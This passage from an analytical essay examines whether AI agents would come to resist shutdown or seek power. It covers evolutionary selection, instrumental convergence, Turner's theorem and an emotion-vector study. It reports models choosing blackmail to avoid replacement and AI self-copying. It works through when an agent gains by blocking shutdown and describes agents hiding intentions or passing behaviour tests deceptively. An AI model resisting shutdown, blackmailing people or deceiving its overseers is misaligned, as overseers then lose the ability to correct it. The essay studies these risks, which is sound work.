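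His story may give a reason to expect drives, though. In it, agents protect themselves as a means to their goals, which they can't reach if they stop functioning. Animals show how a means could turn into a drive over many generations. A hungry fox wants to eat without working out that it needs energy to reproduce. It has that desire because foxes that wanted to eat did better than foxes that didn't. Selection could do something similar to AI agents if it lasted long enough and nobody interfered.

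### Boudry and Friederich's reply

People are likely to interfere in how AI systems are selected, however. *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, accepts that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by selection. But those conditions are minimal, and sheep breeding meets them too, even though the farmer controls the selection.

They describe the differences using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. It works like a graph on which each axis measures one feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves, or how far their success depends on their own qualities rather than luck. Wild animals sit in one corner, where all the features are typical of Darwinian evolution. Empires lie further away because they compete and the successful ones grow, but they don't reproduce. Most computer viruses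 also lie further away, because they multiply without mutating.

The table compares evolution in the wild with AI development on the features that Boudry and Friederich discuss most.

| Feature | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and the mixing of genes | Engineers' decisions, perhaps with some trial and error |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
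| Who passes on traits | One or two parents | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and mating | The choices of developers, customers and regulators |

The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich's argument. When a breeder decides which animals reproduce, the traits the breeder likes spread. People kill dogs that attack humans, or at least don't breed from them, so the meekest dogs have often been the fittest. Hendrycks considered this distinction in an appendix and set it aside, because in biology it makes little theoretical difference whether nature or a breeder selects. Boudry and Friederich agree that both count as selection, but they argue that who selects determines whether the result is selfish.

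This is a good objection, because Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mainly from wild species and may not carry over to bred ones. But it doesn't show that AI will be gentle. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, whatever its temperament. Dogs bred to fight are domesticated by this definition, and AI systems that an army bred for killing would be too.

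### The Russian farm foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-documented attempt to breed an animal for docility. He started in Siberia with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after his death, described the results in *American Scientist* in 1999.

The researchers tested each cub by offering it food and trying to stroke it. Many cubs fled or bit. The team bred only from the tamest, no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes, because they wanted any tameness to come from the genes.

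By the sixth generation, some cubs were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters, and the team had to add a new category, "elite", at the top of its scale. Elite cubs made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth and 70 to 80% by the late 1990s. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' blood levels of certain stress hormones were little more than half those of a comparison group, so the breeding seems to have affected the physiology of fear as well as the foxes' behavior.

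In 1970 the researchers began a separate line by breeding the foxes that were most aggressive towards people, and that line became fiercer. The two lines show how much the foxes' temperament depends on which trait the breeder selects for.

Some of Belyaev's tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, which became famous as evidence that such features come with tameness. Kathryn Lord and colleagues questioned this in 2020 in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*, pointing out that the foxes' ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding them since the nineteenth century. Some of those earlier foxes were already friendly or spotted. Belyaev therefore hadn't started with wild animals, and breeding for tameness may not have caused the floppy ears and spots.

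The foxes' farmed origin is a serious problem for the claim that the experiment recreated the origin of dogs in a few decades. It matters much less here, because the tame and aggressive lines both came from farmed foxes and still ended up behaving very differently. If anything, the criticism suggests that the starting stock matters, which is a concern for AI developers whose models start from training on large amounts of human writing, including writing about revenge.

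Breeding does not fully remove these drives either. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, points out that after thousands of years of domestication, dogs still bite and pigs still resist slaughter. He thinks developers should aim for AI without any self-preservation instinct.

When Belyaev bred foxes for tameness, he had three advantages that an AI company may not have. He could test a fox's tameness by putting a hand in its cage, the foxes could not work out what the test was for, and no competitor was profiting from selling more aggressive foxes.

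### A worked example: hawks and doves

The hawk–dove game illustrates how a penalty works when aggression is advantageous. John Maynard Smith and other biologists developed the game in the 1970s to explain why animals fight less than they might. The numbers below are invented.

Pairs of agents meet at random and want the same prize, worth *V*. A "hawk" fights for it. A "dove" makes a show of wanting it but gives way if the other agent fights. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of the prize, so each gets *V*/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the prize. When two hawks meet, one wins *V* and the other suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by *C*, so the average is (*V* − *C*)/2. In this example, *V* is 4 and *C* is 10.

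| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets, on average | −3 | 4 |
| A dove gets, on average | 0 | 2 |

Agents that score higher leave more copies. Suppose a share *p* of the population are hawks. Then the average scores are:

- Hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*
- Dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

The hawk's advantage, its score minus the dove's, is (*V* − *pC*)/2. This is positive when hawks are rare, so they spread, and negative when they are common, because they keep injuring one another. The population settles where the advantage is zero, at *p* = *V*/*C*. With these numbers, 40% are hawks.

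Now suppose that the people who run the agents impose a penalty *k* on every hawk each time it meets another agent, perhaps by copying it less. The advantage becomes (*V* − *pC*)/2 − *k*, and it is zero when

*p* = (*V* − 2*k*)/*C*

A penalty of 1 cuts the share of hawks to (4 − 2)/10, or 20%, and a penalty of 2 cuts it to zero. Fights decline faster than the share of hawks because each fight requires two hawks. They happen in 16% of meetings without a penalty and in 4% with a penalty of 1.

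Hawks disappear once the penalty reaches half the value of the prize. The severity of injuries doesn't affect this threshold, because a rare hawk almost never meets another hawk. The penalty has to cancel the benefit of taking the whole prize from a dove, worth 4, instead of having an even chance of it, worth 2.

If operators instead reward each hawk with 1, because they profit from its winnings, *k* is −1 and the share of hawks rises to 60%. At a reward of 3, every agent is a hawk. These results illustrate Boudry and Friederich's point about fighting dogs.

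The penalty needed also depends on how often operators recognise hawks. If they recognise only half of the hawks at each meeting, they have to double the penalty to 4 to get the same effect. If they recognise one in ten, they have to raise it to 20.

The agents in this example are equally strong, meet as strangers and never change their strategy, whereas real agents could assess an opponent's strength, remember who attacked them or behave like doves whenever an operator is watching. All the operators impose the same penalty, although in practice some might impose none. The game also doesn't specify motives, so a hawk might be acting out of anger or following its owner's instructions without emotion.

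### Would competition reward docile machines?

So a lot depends on whether companies and governments would penalise aggressive AI or quietly reward it. Boudry and Friederich are fairly optimistic. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards.

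Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from aircraft in two important ways. It has far more uses, so regulators can't concentrate on a short list of possible failures. Engineers also don't understand the inside of an AI system the way they understand a jet engine. To the second point, they reply that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing genetics. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but the farmers still chose what to plant.

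The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who published a paper on "evolvable AI" in 2026, side with Hendrycks. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections. One is that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a publicly released model. Even if its developer selected for docility, a social media platform might select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and a criminal for whatever gets past a filter. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders. He thinks that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. That seems right about AI as a whole, but a few aggressive systems could still do a lot of harm.

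Müller and his co-authors also object that breeding cattle for milk doesn't make them harder to control, whereas breeding AI for intelligence might. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than any human and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only move chess pieces, so it's a poor guide to an agent that can send emails and write software.

The most important disagreement is about testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI will only be able to judge it by its behaviour, and so could miss rare but disastrous failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders had the same problem. However, a dog can't work out which traits its breeder wants and pretend to have them.

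In their original paper, Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent that understood its situation would try to undermine its own domestication. But they call the argument nearly circular, because the agent would have to be selfish before it had any reason to hide its selfishness. If selection produced the selfishness, it would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and breeding against it.

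This answer works against Hendrycks only if selfishness has no other source. If a model picked up a little selfishness from human writing, or worked out that its goal required it, selection would only have to favour the models that hid it well. Boudry cites newer models' better scores on tests of their behaviour as evidence that domestication is succeeding. The scores are encouraging, but the same worry applies, because a model that had learned to recognise the tests would also score well.

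### AI that goes feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what could happen if AI systems escaped human control and began to copy themselves and compete for computing power and money. Nobody would be breeding them for docility any more. Boudry and Friederich think that superintelligent AIs that became feral in this way, like escaped domesticated animals, could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off, which would be a grave danger. Heylighen's account is generally reassuring, but he makes a similar exception for AI agents that needed electricity to multiply, which might start competing with people for it.

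Blind selection already happens in software on a small scale. Tierra is a simulated world in which simple programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human supervision. It has produced parasites, some of which live off other parasites. The programs are confined to the simulation, but they are good evidence that blind selection can produce selfish behaviour in software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, is closer to current AI development. Boudry classes it as domesticated because the agents multiply only if they do well on programming tests that people chose.

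Researchers disagree about how close real AI systems are to going feral. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and another in which they broke into computers to do it. Müller and colleagues accept that this behavior isn't yet a result of evolution, which would also require the copies to have heritable differences that affect how well they spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how far a system has acquired such abilities, because a distinction between "bred" and "feral" is hard to enforce without a threshold.

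Boudry thinks somebody will probably release self-copying AI one day, by accident or on purpose, and he supports a ban. But he doesn't expect such AI to end the world, because computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and docile AI could help hunt down feral AI. Müller and his co-authors are more worried, because imperfect attempts to wipe out feral AI would leave behind the systems best at evading them, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria.

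A commenter on Boudry's essay argued, more hopefully, that feral dogs differ from wolves because their ancestors were pets, and are still more likely to lick a person than bite one. Escaped AI would likewise start with whatever temperament its developers had given it. How long that temperament would last depends on what the new environment rewards. In the hawk–dove example, the penalty disappears when the operators do, and a population with even a few hawks left drifts back towards 40% hawks.

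## The view that goals alone produce self-protection and power-seeking

Natural selection takes many generations to build a survival drive, but Omohundro, Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that an agent could start protecting itself on its first day, because it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. It could do this without fearing death, as long as it had a goal, understood how being switched off would affect that goal, and had a way to prevent the shutdown.

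### The argument

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave a version that he said his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends. A robot whose goal is to play good chess plays no chess while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Similar reasoning gives it other things to want:

- More resources would help it play better, so it should try to get them.
- If somebody changed its goal, it would play less chess, so it should resist the change.
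- Copies of the robot could play more chess than one robot can, so it should make copies.
- Better algorithms would improve its play, so it should rewrite its own.

In his earlier essay for Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro also wrote that a robot with copies of itself would spread them out so that no single accident could destroy them all. It would still protect itself, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of its copies' commitment.

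Omohundro says his argument about self-protection and power-seeking applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees and bacteria. He was replying to critics who said it applied only to evolved systems, or only to emotional ones. He allows for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks they hardly matter for real systems.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can't count on a very intelligent machine to have sensible aims. Bostrom argues that if instrumental convergence is also right, we can still partly predict what the machine would do. Russell, in *Scientific American*, called self-preservation a logical consequence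 of a machine's having a purpose.

### A shutdown calculation

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each day it works on a 10-day task. There is a 50% chance that an engineer will shut it down for good after day one. The agent can accept the risk and work as normal, or spend day one making the shutdown impossible and earn nothing that day.

- If it accepts the risk, it earns 1 point on day one and has an even chance of 9 more, so it expects 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 points.
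- If it prevents the shutdown, it earns 0 on day one and a certain 9 afterwards, which makes 9 points.

An agent that cares only about points therefore prevents the shutdown. More generally, if the task lasts *T* days and the chance of shutdown is *q*, accepting the risk earns an average of 1 + (1 − *q*)(*T* − 1) points, and preventing the shutdown earns *T* − 1. Prevention is better whenever *q*(*T* − 1) is greater than 1, such as when a 10-day task has a risk above one in nine or a task with a 50% risk lasts more than three days.

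Small changes to the goal can reverse the result.

| Version of the task | Accept the risk | Prevent the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.5 | 9 |
| The task ends on day one | 1 | 0 |
| Each day counts half as much as the day before | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| The agent wants the work done by anyone, and an equally good replacement would take over | 10 | 9 |
| Stopping on request earns 9 points | 10 | 9 |
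| Preventing the shutdown costs 4 points | 5.5 | 5 |

When the task ends on day one, the agent has nothing left to protect, like LeCun's robot after it has delivered the coffee. An impatient agent, which values each day half as much as the one before, also accepts the risk, because it places little value on the days it might lose.

Making "stop when asked" part of the goal also works, but only if the reward for stopping is the right size. If the agent gets *s* points for stopping on request, accepting the risk is worth 5.5 + 0.5*s*, which is more than 9 when *s* is above 7. But if *s* is above 9, the agent gains more from being asked to stop than from continuing to work, so it has a reason to provoke the engineer into asking. If it could block the shutdown without losing a day's work, any *s* below 9 would be too little, and only an *s* of exactly 9 would give it no reason either to block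 the shutdown or to provoke the request.

A penalty for preventing the shutdown needs to exceed 3.5 points in this case. For a 100-day task it would need to exceed 48.5 points, so a penalty that works for short tasks can fail for a long one.

### Where the two sides part

On 26 September 2019, LeCun shared the article he had written with Zador, and an argument about instrumental convergence followed. The participants disagreed about whether anyone would build a robot like the one in Russell's coffee example, but nobody found a mistake in the example.

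LeCun's main answer in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* was that engineers would add safeguards to the goal, like the 4-point penalty in the table. He said that cars without brakes would kill people, but nobody is stupid enough to build them. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many caveats to write them all into a goal, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

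Russell's example of a bad goal came from Facebook, where LeCun worked. The company had stopped maximising clicks, and Russell took this as proof that it had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought it showed the opposite, because people changed the objective when bad side effects appeared. He wanted AI systems to have goals that their handlers could easily retrain.

LeCun is right that being able to correct a goal is valuable, but Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist such correction. A capable agent might resist a new objective, which Facebook's ranking system couldn't do. The safeguard therefore has to be in place before the agent can plan well enough to get around it.

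Zador argued that killing people would be a strange way for Russell's robot to avoid being switched off, like answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. He thought humans notice that solution first because violence is one of our own habits. A robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that we also want to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. I think both are right. The calculation predicts that the agent will prevent the shutdown but not how, so it is a better argument for expecting resistance than aggression.

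LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals motivate behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. This isn't convincing, because an orangutan that lives alone has little to gain from dominance and so has little instrumental reason to seek it. People want money mostly for what it buys, and some want it very badly, so instrumental goals can motivate behaviour strongly.

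The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the answer depended on whether people can give machines the right values, and he wasn't sure they could. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous enough for any of this to matter. That objection was reasonable in 2019, but it's hard to apply to agents that can run a company's email.

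Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who was trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence at the time, thought the debate was confused. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he wrote that the participants should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best plan, or that the agent learns to seek power, given the world it acts in and the goals it might have.

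### What Turner's theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered the first half of that question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied optimal policies, meaning rules of behaviour that earn as much reward as possible, and asked which choices such policies make across many reward functions in the same environment.

Here is a small decision tree of the kind their theorem covers:

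- **Shut down.** The agent ends up in OFF and stays there.
- **Stay on.** The agent then picks one of three endings and stays there:
  - A
  - B
  - C

Suppose the four endings are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points a day, in some order, and the agent cares only about its long-run average. OFF scores highest in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so shutting down is best in those 6 and staying on is best in the other 18.

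The proof starts with any reward function that makes OFF the best ending and swaps the scores of OFF and A, so that the agent should now stay on. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and there are more of the second kind because the best ending could also be B or C. If staying on led to a thousand possible endings, OFF would rank first in only one of every 1,001 orderings.

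The same reasoning applies to much bigger environments, such as the video game Pac-Man. The game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of different situations. Turner and colleagues kept the rules of movement but considered other ways of scoring that had nothing to do with eating dots. Under most of these, it was better to avoid immediate death.

Turner and colleagues define "power" as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many reward functions. If each ending gets a random score between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one ending can expect a score of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two can expect 2/3 because it takes the better one. Power in this sense means having options, and needn't involve power over anybody. They say they don't yet formally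 understand when seeking power would take it away from others, though they suspect it often would.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most rearrangements of the scores, with each counted equally. But engineers don't choose goals at random. Someone who wants a robot to accept shutdown will try to pick one of the 6 orders that favour OFF, and the theorem doesn't predict how often they will succeed. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that goals without bad power-seeking may be hard to specify.

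The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite and that the agent sees all of it and acts optimally. Real agents see only part of their environment and make mistakes. Turner came to agree with a critic that optimal policies had been the wrong thing to study, and his later work extends the result to some agents that are far from optimal.

His more serious reservation is that his paper treated a reward function as specifying what an agent wants. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he calls this a misconception, because training an agent on a reward doesn't necessarily make the agent want it. So the theorem doesn't show that training an agent on a typical reward function will make it seek power. It is more relevant to an agent that already has a goal and plans well.

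It is also a mistake to treat shutdown as a single outcome, because the world carries on after an agent is off. If the agent wants a disease cured, being replaced by a better researcher is very different from being shut down without a replacement. That is why the agent in the table accepts the risk when an equally good replacement is available. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, models sometimes resorted to blackmail even when the replacement shared their priorities.

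### Could a real agent reason this way?

Heylighen thinks instrumental convergence relies on an impossible kind of agent, one that derives every decision from a single goal. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, such an agent would have to compare 30<sup>60</sup> sequences, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The calculation is even harder outside chess, because an AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots and nesting birds, as well as every human being. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but the metal can rust. Heylighen concludes that no computer could calculate a realistic utility function, which is a formula that scores every outcome by how much the agent values it.

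This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would plan to eliminate everything that could ever get in its way, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would resist being switched off. Chess programs protect their king and beat the best human players without comparing all those sequences. An agent that reads an email saying it will be shut down doesn't need a list of every obstacle in the world to recognize that the shutdown is one. Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, compares this kind of planning to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed.

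Heylighen also argues that language models pick steps because they seem plausible by the standards of the people whose writing the models learned from, not just because they lead to a goal. On this view, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh as raw material. That example seems right, but the argument is less reassuring about milder misconduct, such as lying to keep a job, which people find quite plausible.

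Boudry makes a different objection in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL learns that the crew plan to disconnect it and starts killing them. It says it is afraid when the surviving astronaut removes its memory. Boudry thinks we project animal instincts onto machines when we expect this of real AI, which people breed for docility. This is a fair objection to HAL's terror, but even a computer that felt no fear could have a reason to stop the crew if its mission was unfinished.

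### Do different goals really lead to the same means?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the convergence is as broad as Bostrom claims. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper he later published as "Instrumental Divergence", he used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, protect its desires from change or give it more choices later. He didn't find a general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources or improving itself. He concluded that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

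Gallow's result partly agrees with Turner's, since an agent that stays on usually has more choices later. But randomly chosen desires are a poor guide to danger or safety, because nobody will build agents with random desires. People will want agents that make money, write software or run laboratories, and those jobs take time and resources. An agent with one of these goals has more reason to stay on and gather resources than an agent with an arbitrary wish about how pebbles are arranged on a beach. The people who build the more useful agent may also give it limits that random desires would lack.

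Byrnes thinks instrumental convergence comes from preferences about the state of the world weeks, months or years from now, because efforts to survive or gain resources then have time to become useful. He calls these preferences "consequentialist". Someone may also care about keeping a promise, or about what kind of person they are being at this moment, and these other preferences can stop them from doing whatever would bring about the future they want.

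Byrnes thinks it would be a bad plan to build agents with no consequentialist preferences. Developers might fail, and if they succeeded, their agents would get very little done, since "it's hard to get things done except by wanting things to get done". A less careful company would soon outcompete them. But he also rejects the idea that powerful agents must care only about outcomes. People have a mixture of motives, and societies of such people still developed language, science and a global economy.

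How well a mixture works depends on how the motives combine. If an agent's dislike of deceiving its engineers takes 10 points off any plan that involves it, the agent will accept the risk of shutdown in the 10-day task but deceive them in the 100-day task, where preventing the shutdown is worth 48.5 points more. If it won't consider plans that involve deceiving them, the length of the task makes no difference. Byrnes admits that nobody has worked out how to give a reliable mixture of motives to a powerful agent of the brain-like kind he studies.

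He also explains why the problem could stay hidden for years. Today, when an agent misbehaves, its developers switch it off, change its reward function or training, and try again. This works well until an agent can anticipate it. A good enough planner would treat the developers' likely reaction as an obstacle, and might behave well until it had secured a copy of itself somewhere else.

### How this differs from anger, fear and love of rank

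Suppose the engineer in the 10-day example tries to shut the agent down, fails and can't try again. An angry person might well spend the next day getting even. A purely calculating agent would go back to work, because revenge would lose it a point and gain it nothing unless it discouraged somebody else.

It would also have no particular reason to show hostility. It could threaten people if it expected a threat to work, but open resistance would warn the engineers. Byrnes expects a capable agent in this position to conceal its intentions. It might look more cooperative to an observer than a bad-tempered agent would.

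The calculating agent's caution would depend on how much it stood to lose, whereas fear can persist after the danger has passed. The agent might do a great deal to survive on day two of its task but nothing to save itself on day ten, after it had earned its last point.

The calculating agent also wouldn't care about rank for its own sake. It would accept being the lowest-ranking member of a company as readily as being its head, if its manager gave it everything it asked for. Someone with Byrnes's proposed drive to feel feared would find that low position hard to bear. The agent would try to change its position only if the manager started getting in its way.

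## The view that language models learn these patterns from human writing

People, unlike a purely calculating agent, bear grudges and resent low rank, and they have written a great deal about it. A language model learns by predicting that writing, so it could pick up the habit of retaliating or trying to preserve itself without having an evolved drive to do so or reasoning that its goal requires it.

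### From predicting people to acting like one

Anthropic argues that a natural way for a language model to predict human writing well is to form internal patterns that link the situations that trigger an emotion to the behaviour that usually follows. For example, a story might say that a manager has told a clerk her job will end on Friday, and that she has found out he steals from the company. In novels and news reports, some clerks in this position plead, some leave quietly and some threaten to call the police. The model has to give each continuation roughly the right probability, and a threat should become more likely if the story has shown that she is desperate. By the same reasoning, the model probably has patterns for hunger, tiredness and many other human states.

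Knowledge of these patterns is fairly harmless while a language model is only writing about people, but it can become a disposition once the model has to write what it will do itself. Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model, in which post-training picks out and refines one character, the assistant, from the many that the language model learned to write. Anthropic compares the language model to a method actor, whose beliefs about what a character feels affect the performance.

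A calculation with invented numbers shows how an unwanted trait could survive post-training. Suppose a pretrained model treats the assistant as a calm character with probability 30%, an anxious one with probability 40% and a hostile one with probability 30%. Developers then train it on thousands of polite, helpful conversations, none of which involves a threat. The hostile character seldom talks like that, so its probability falls to almost nothing. The calm and anxious characters are equally likely to talk like that, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 4. The probability that the assistant is anxious is now 4/7, or about 57%. If an anxious character threatened with shutdown resorts to blackmail half the time and a calm one never does, the model will resort to blackmail in about 29% of such cases.

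If training then includes one example in which the assistant accepts a shutdown, the anxious character's weight halves, because that character would have accepted only half the time. The odds become 3 to 2, and the blackmail rate falls to 20%. Real training adjusts a huge number of internal values rather than keeping a list of three characters, but the same problem can arise wherever a good character and a bad one would behave the same way in ordinary conversations.

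*When emotion descriptors fail*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to calling the assistant a character because an actor can drop a role, whereas post-training changes the model itself, and the assistant's tendencies persist through most role-play. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with acting, but the calculation works the same way whether or not the model could stop being the assistant.

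This view leads to different predictions from the argument about goals. A copied habit should appear where a person would show it, even if it achieves nothing. For example, a calculating agent with ten thousand other copies at work has little reason to care whether somebody stops one copy, but a model that imitates people might treat this as a death.

### How the researchers found the emotion vectors

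The best evidence for this view comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Sofroniew and colleagues published in April 2026. They compiled 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which a character felt each one. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that the model wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or just over 200,000 in total. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the feeling through what the character did, said, thought and sensed.

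The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which at each point in a text is a long list of numbers. To get the vector for an emotion, they took the average activity on that emotion's stories and subtracted the average on the other emotions' stories. They also removed the main ways activity varies during unemotional dialogues, since these are unrelated to emotion.

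Suppose a toy model's activity is just three numbers. Its average is (3, 1, 0) on stories about fear and (1, 1, 2) on the other stories, so its "afraid" vector is the difference, (2, 0, −2). We measure how strongly a new passage activates the vector by multiplying the passage's numbers by the vector's, one by one, and adding the results. A passage with activity (4, 2, 1) scores 8 + 0 − 2 = 6. One with activity (1, 2, 4) scores 2 + 0 − 8 = −6, so it looks much less like a story about fear.

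Steering changes the model's activity instead of measuring it. Adding half of the "afraid" vector to (1, 2, 4) gives (2, 2, 3), which raises the score from −6 to −2, and the model continues writing from the changed activity. Adding more of the vector raises the score further, and subtracting it lowers the score.

Similar emotions have similar vectors. The 171 vectors differ most along a dimension that closely matches what psychologists call valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.81. Another dimension runs from calm to excited. Across a large and varied collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion.

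### Vocabulary or something more

Barenholtz doubts that results like these show a model has concepts of emotions. A story about desperation uses different words from a story about pride, even when it never names the emotion. In one of the study's examples, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he is facing arrest. Texts about desperation often mention arrests and lost jobs.

To test this, he used a much cruder tool called static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each story by the average of its words' vectors. This ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same average. The original stories weren't public, so he used 709 similar ones about 12 emotions, written by another model. His method picked the right emotion for 41 to 51% of the stories he had held back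 for testing, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common emotion.

So a good part of the evidence that a program can read emotions from Claude's activity would also exist if that activity reflected only vocabulary. Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does reflect only vocabulary. He says his method can't test two other kinds of evidence, which come from steering and from prompts that change only a number.

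The first kind comes from a test in which a user tells the model they have taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. The researchers varied the dose, kept nearly all the other words the same, and measured the emotion vectors just before the model replied. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so, according to Anthropic. According to *When emotion descriptors fail*, the user also said they felt great, in which case the model wasn't simply mirroring the user's mood. The vectors' activity reflected how dangerous the situation was, which requires some knowledge of what the number means.

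Anthropic gives other examples from realistic conversations:

- The "angry" vector was active while the model reasoned about a request to get young, lower-income users who spend heavily to spend more time on a product.
- The "surprised" vector jumped when a user mentioned an attached contract that wasn't there.
- The "desperate" vector became active late in a long coding session, when the model noticed that it was using up the amount of text it was allowed to process.

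In the last example, the model was running out of a resource that no person has ever run out of, but this resembles running out of time or money. If the model learned about desperation from human stories, it seems to have applied what it learned to its own circumstances.

The vectors also apply to more than one character. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a paper on what such findings do and don't establish, notes that the model represents the speaker's emotions separately from the other party's. The speaker's emotions overlap with the vectors from the third-person stories, as one would expect if the model uses the same knowledge to write about people and to write as the assistant.

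### The preference test

Emotions usually make an animal want something, so the researchers next studied the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities, from appealing ones, such as "be trusted with something important to someone", to repugnant ones, such as helping to cheat elderly people out of their savings. They offered these to the model in pairs and recorded which it chose.

The model tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. This correlation could arise without a causal link, because developers train models to refuse fraud, for example, and people also write about fraud in unpleasant terms. To test for a causal link, the researchers steered the model with an emotion vector while it read one of the options. This shifted its preference for that option, and vectors for pleasant emotions made it more attractive, so at least part of the connection is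 causal.

### Blackmail under steering

In the study's blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. At that point the model was representing the executive's desperation. The vector became active again when the model began to write its own response, and it peaked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. The vector's activity returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

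The unreleased early snapshot the researchers tested committed blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Goldenberg and Gross report that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers steered the model towards desperation and away from calm, and fell to 0% when they steered it the opposite way. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, gives the same figures but attributes the 72% to the "desperate" vector alone and the 0% to the "calm" vector alone. According to Anthropic's own summary, "desperate" raised the rate and "calm" lowered it, so each vector had an effect, whichever account of the 72% and 0% figures is right.

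The fall to 0% when the model was steered towards calm is more informative than the rise to 72% when it was steered towards desperation. Steering a model hard enough towards desperation might produce behaviour that would never occur otherwise, just as a strong current in the hypothalamus can make a cat attack unprovoked. But the model blackmailed 22% of the time without any steering. If calming the model eliminates the blackmail, the blackmail probably depended on the model not being calm to begin with. It's hard to be sure, because strong steering towards calm might also make the model passive about everything.

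Subtracting the "calm" vector had a large effect. In one case the model wrote, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." This sounds more like a cornered character in a thriller than an agent working out how to protect its assigned goal.

Anthropic reports that reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, as though the model had lost its hesitation, so unpleasant emotions don't always make the model behave worse. People often refrain from bad behaviour because they are nervous about the consequences, and the model may have learned the same pattern. Removing all fear from Claude might therefore make it more dangerous.

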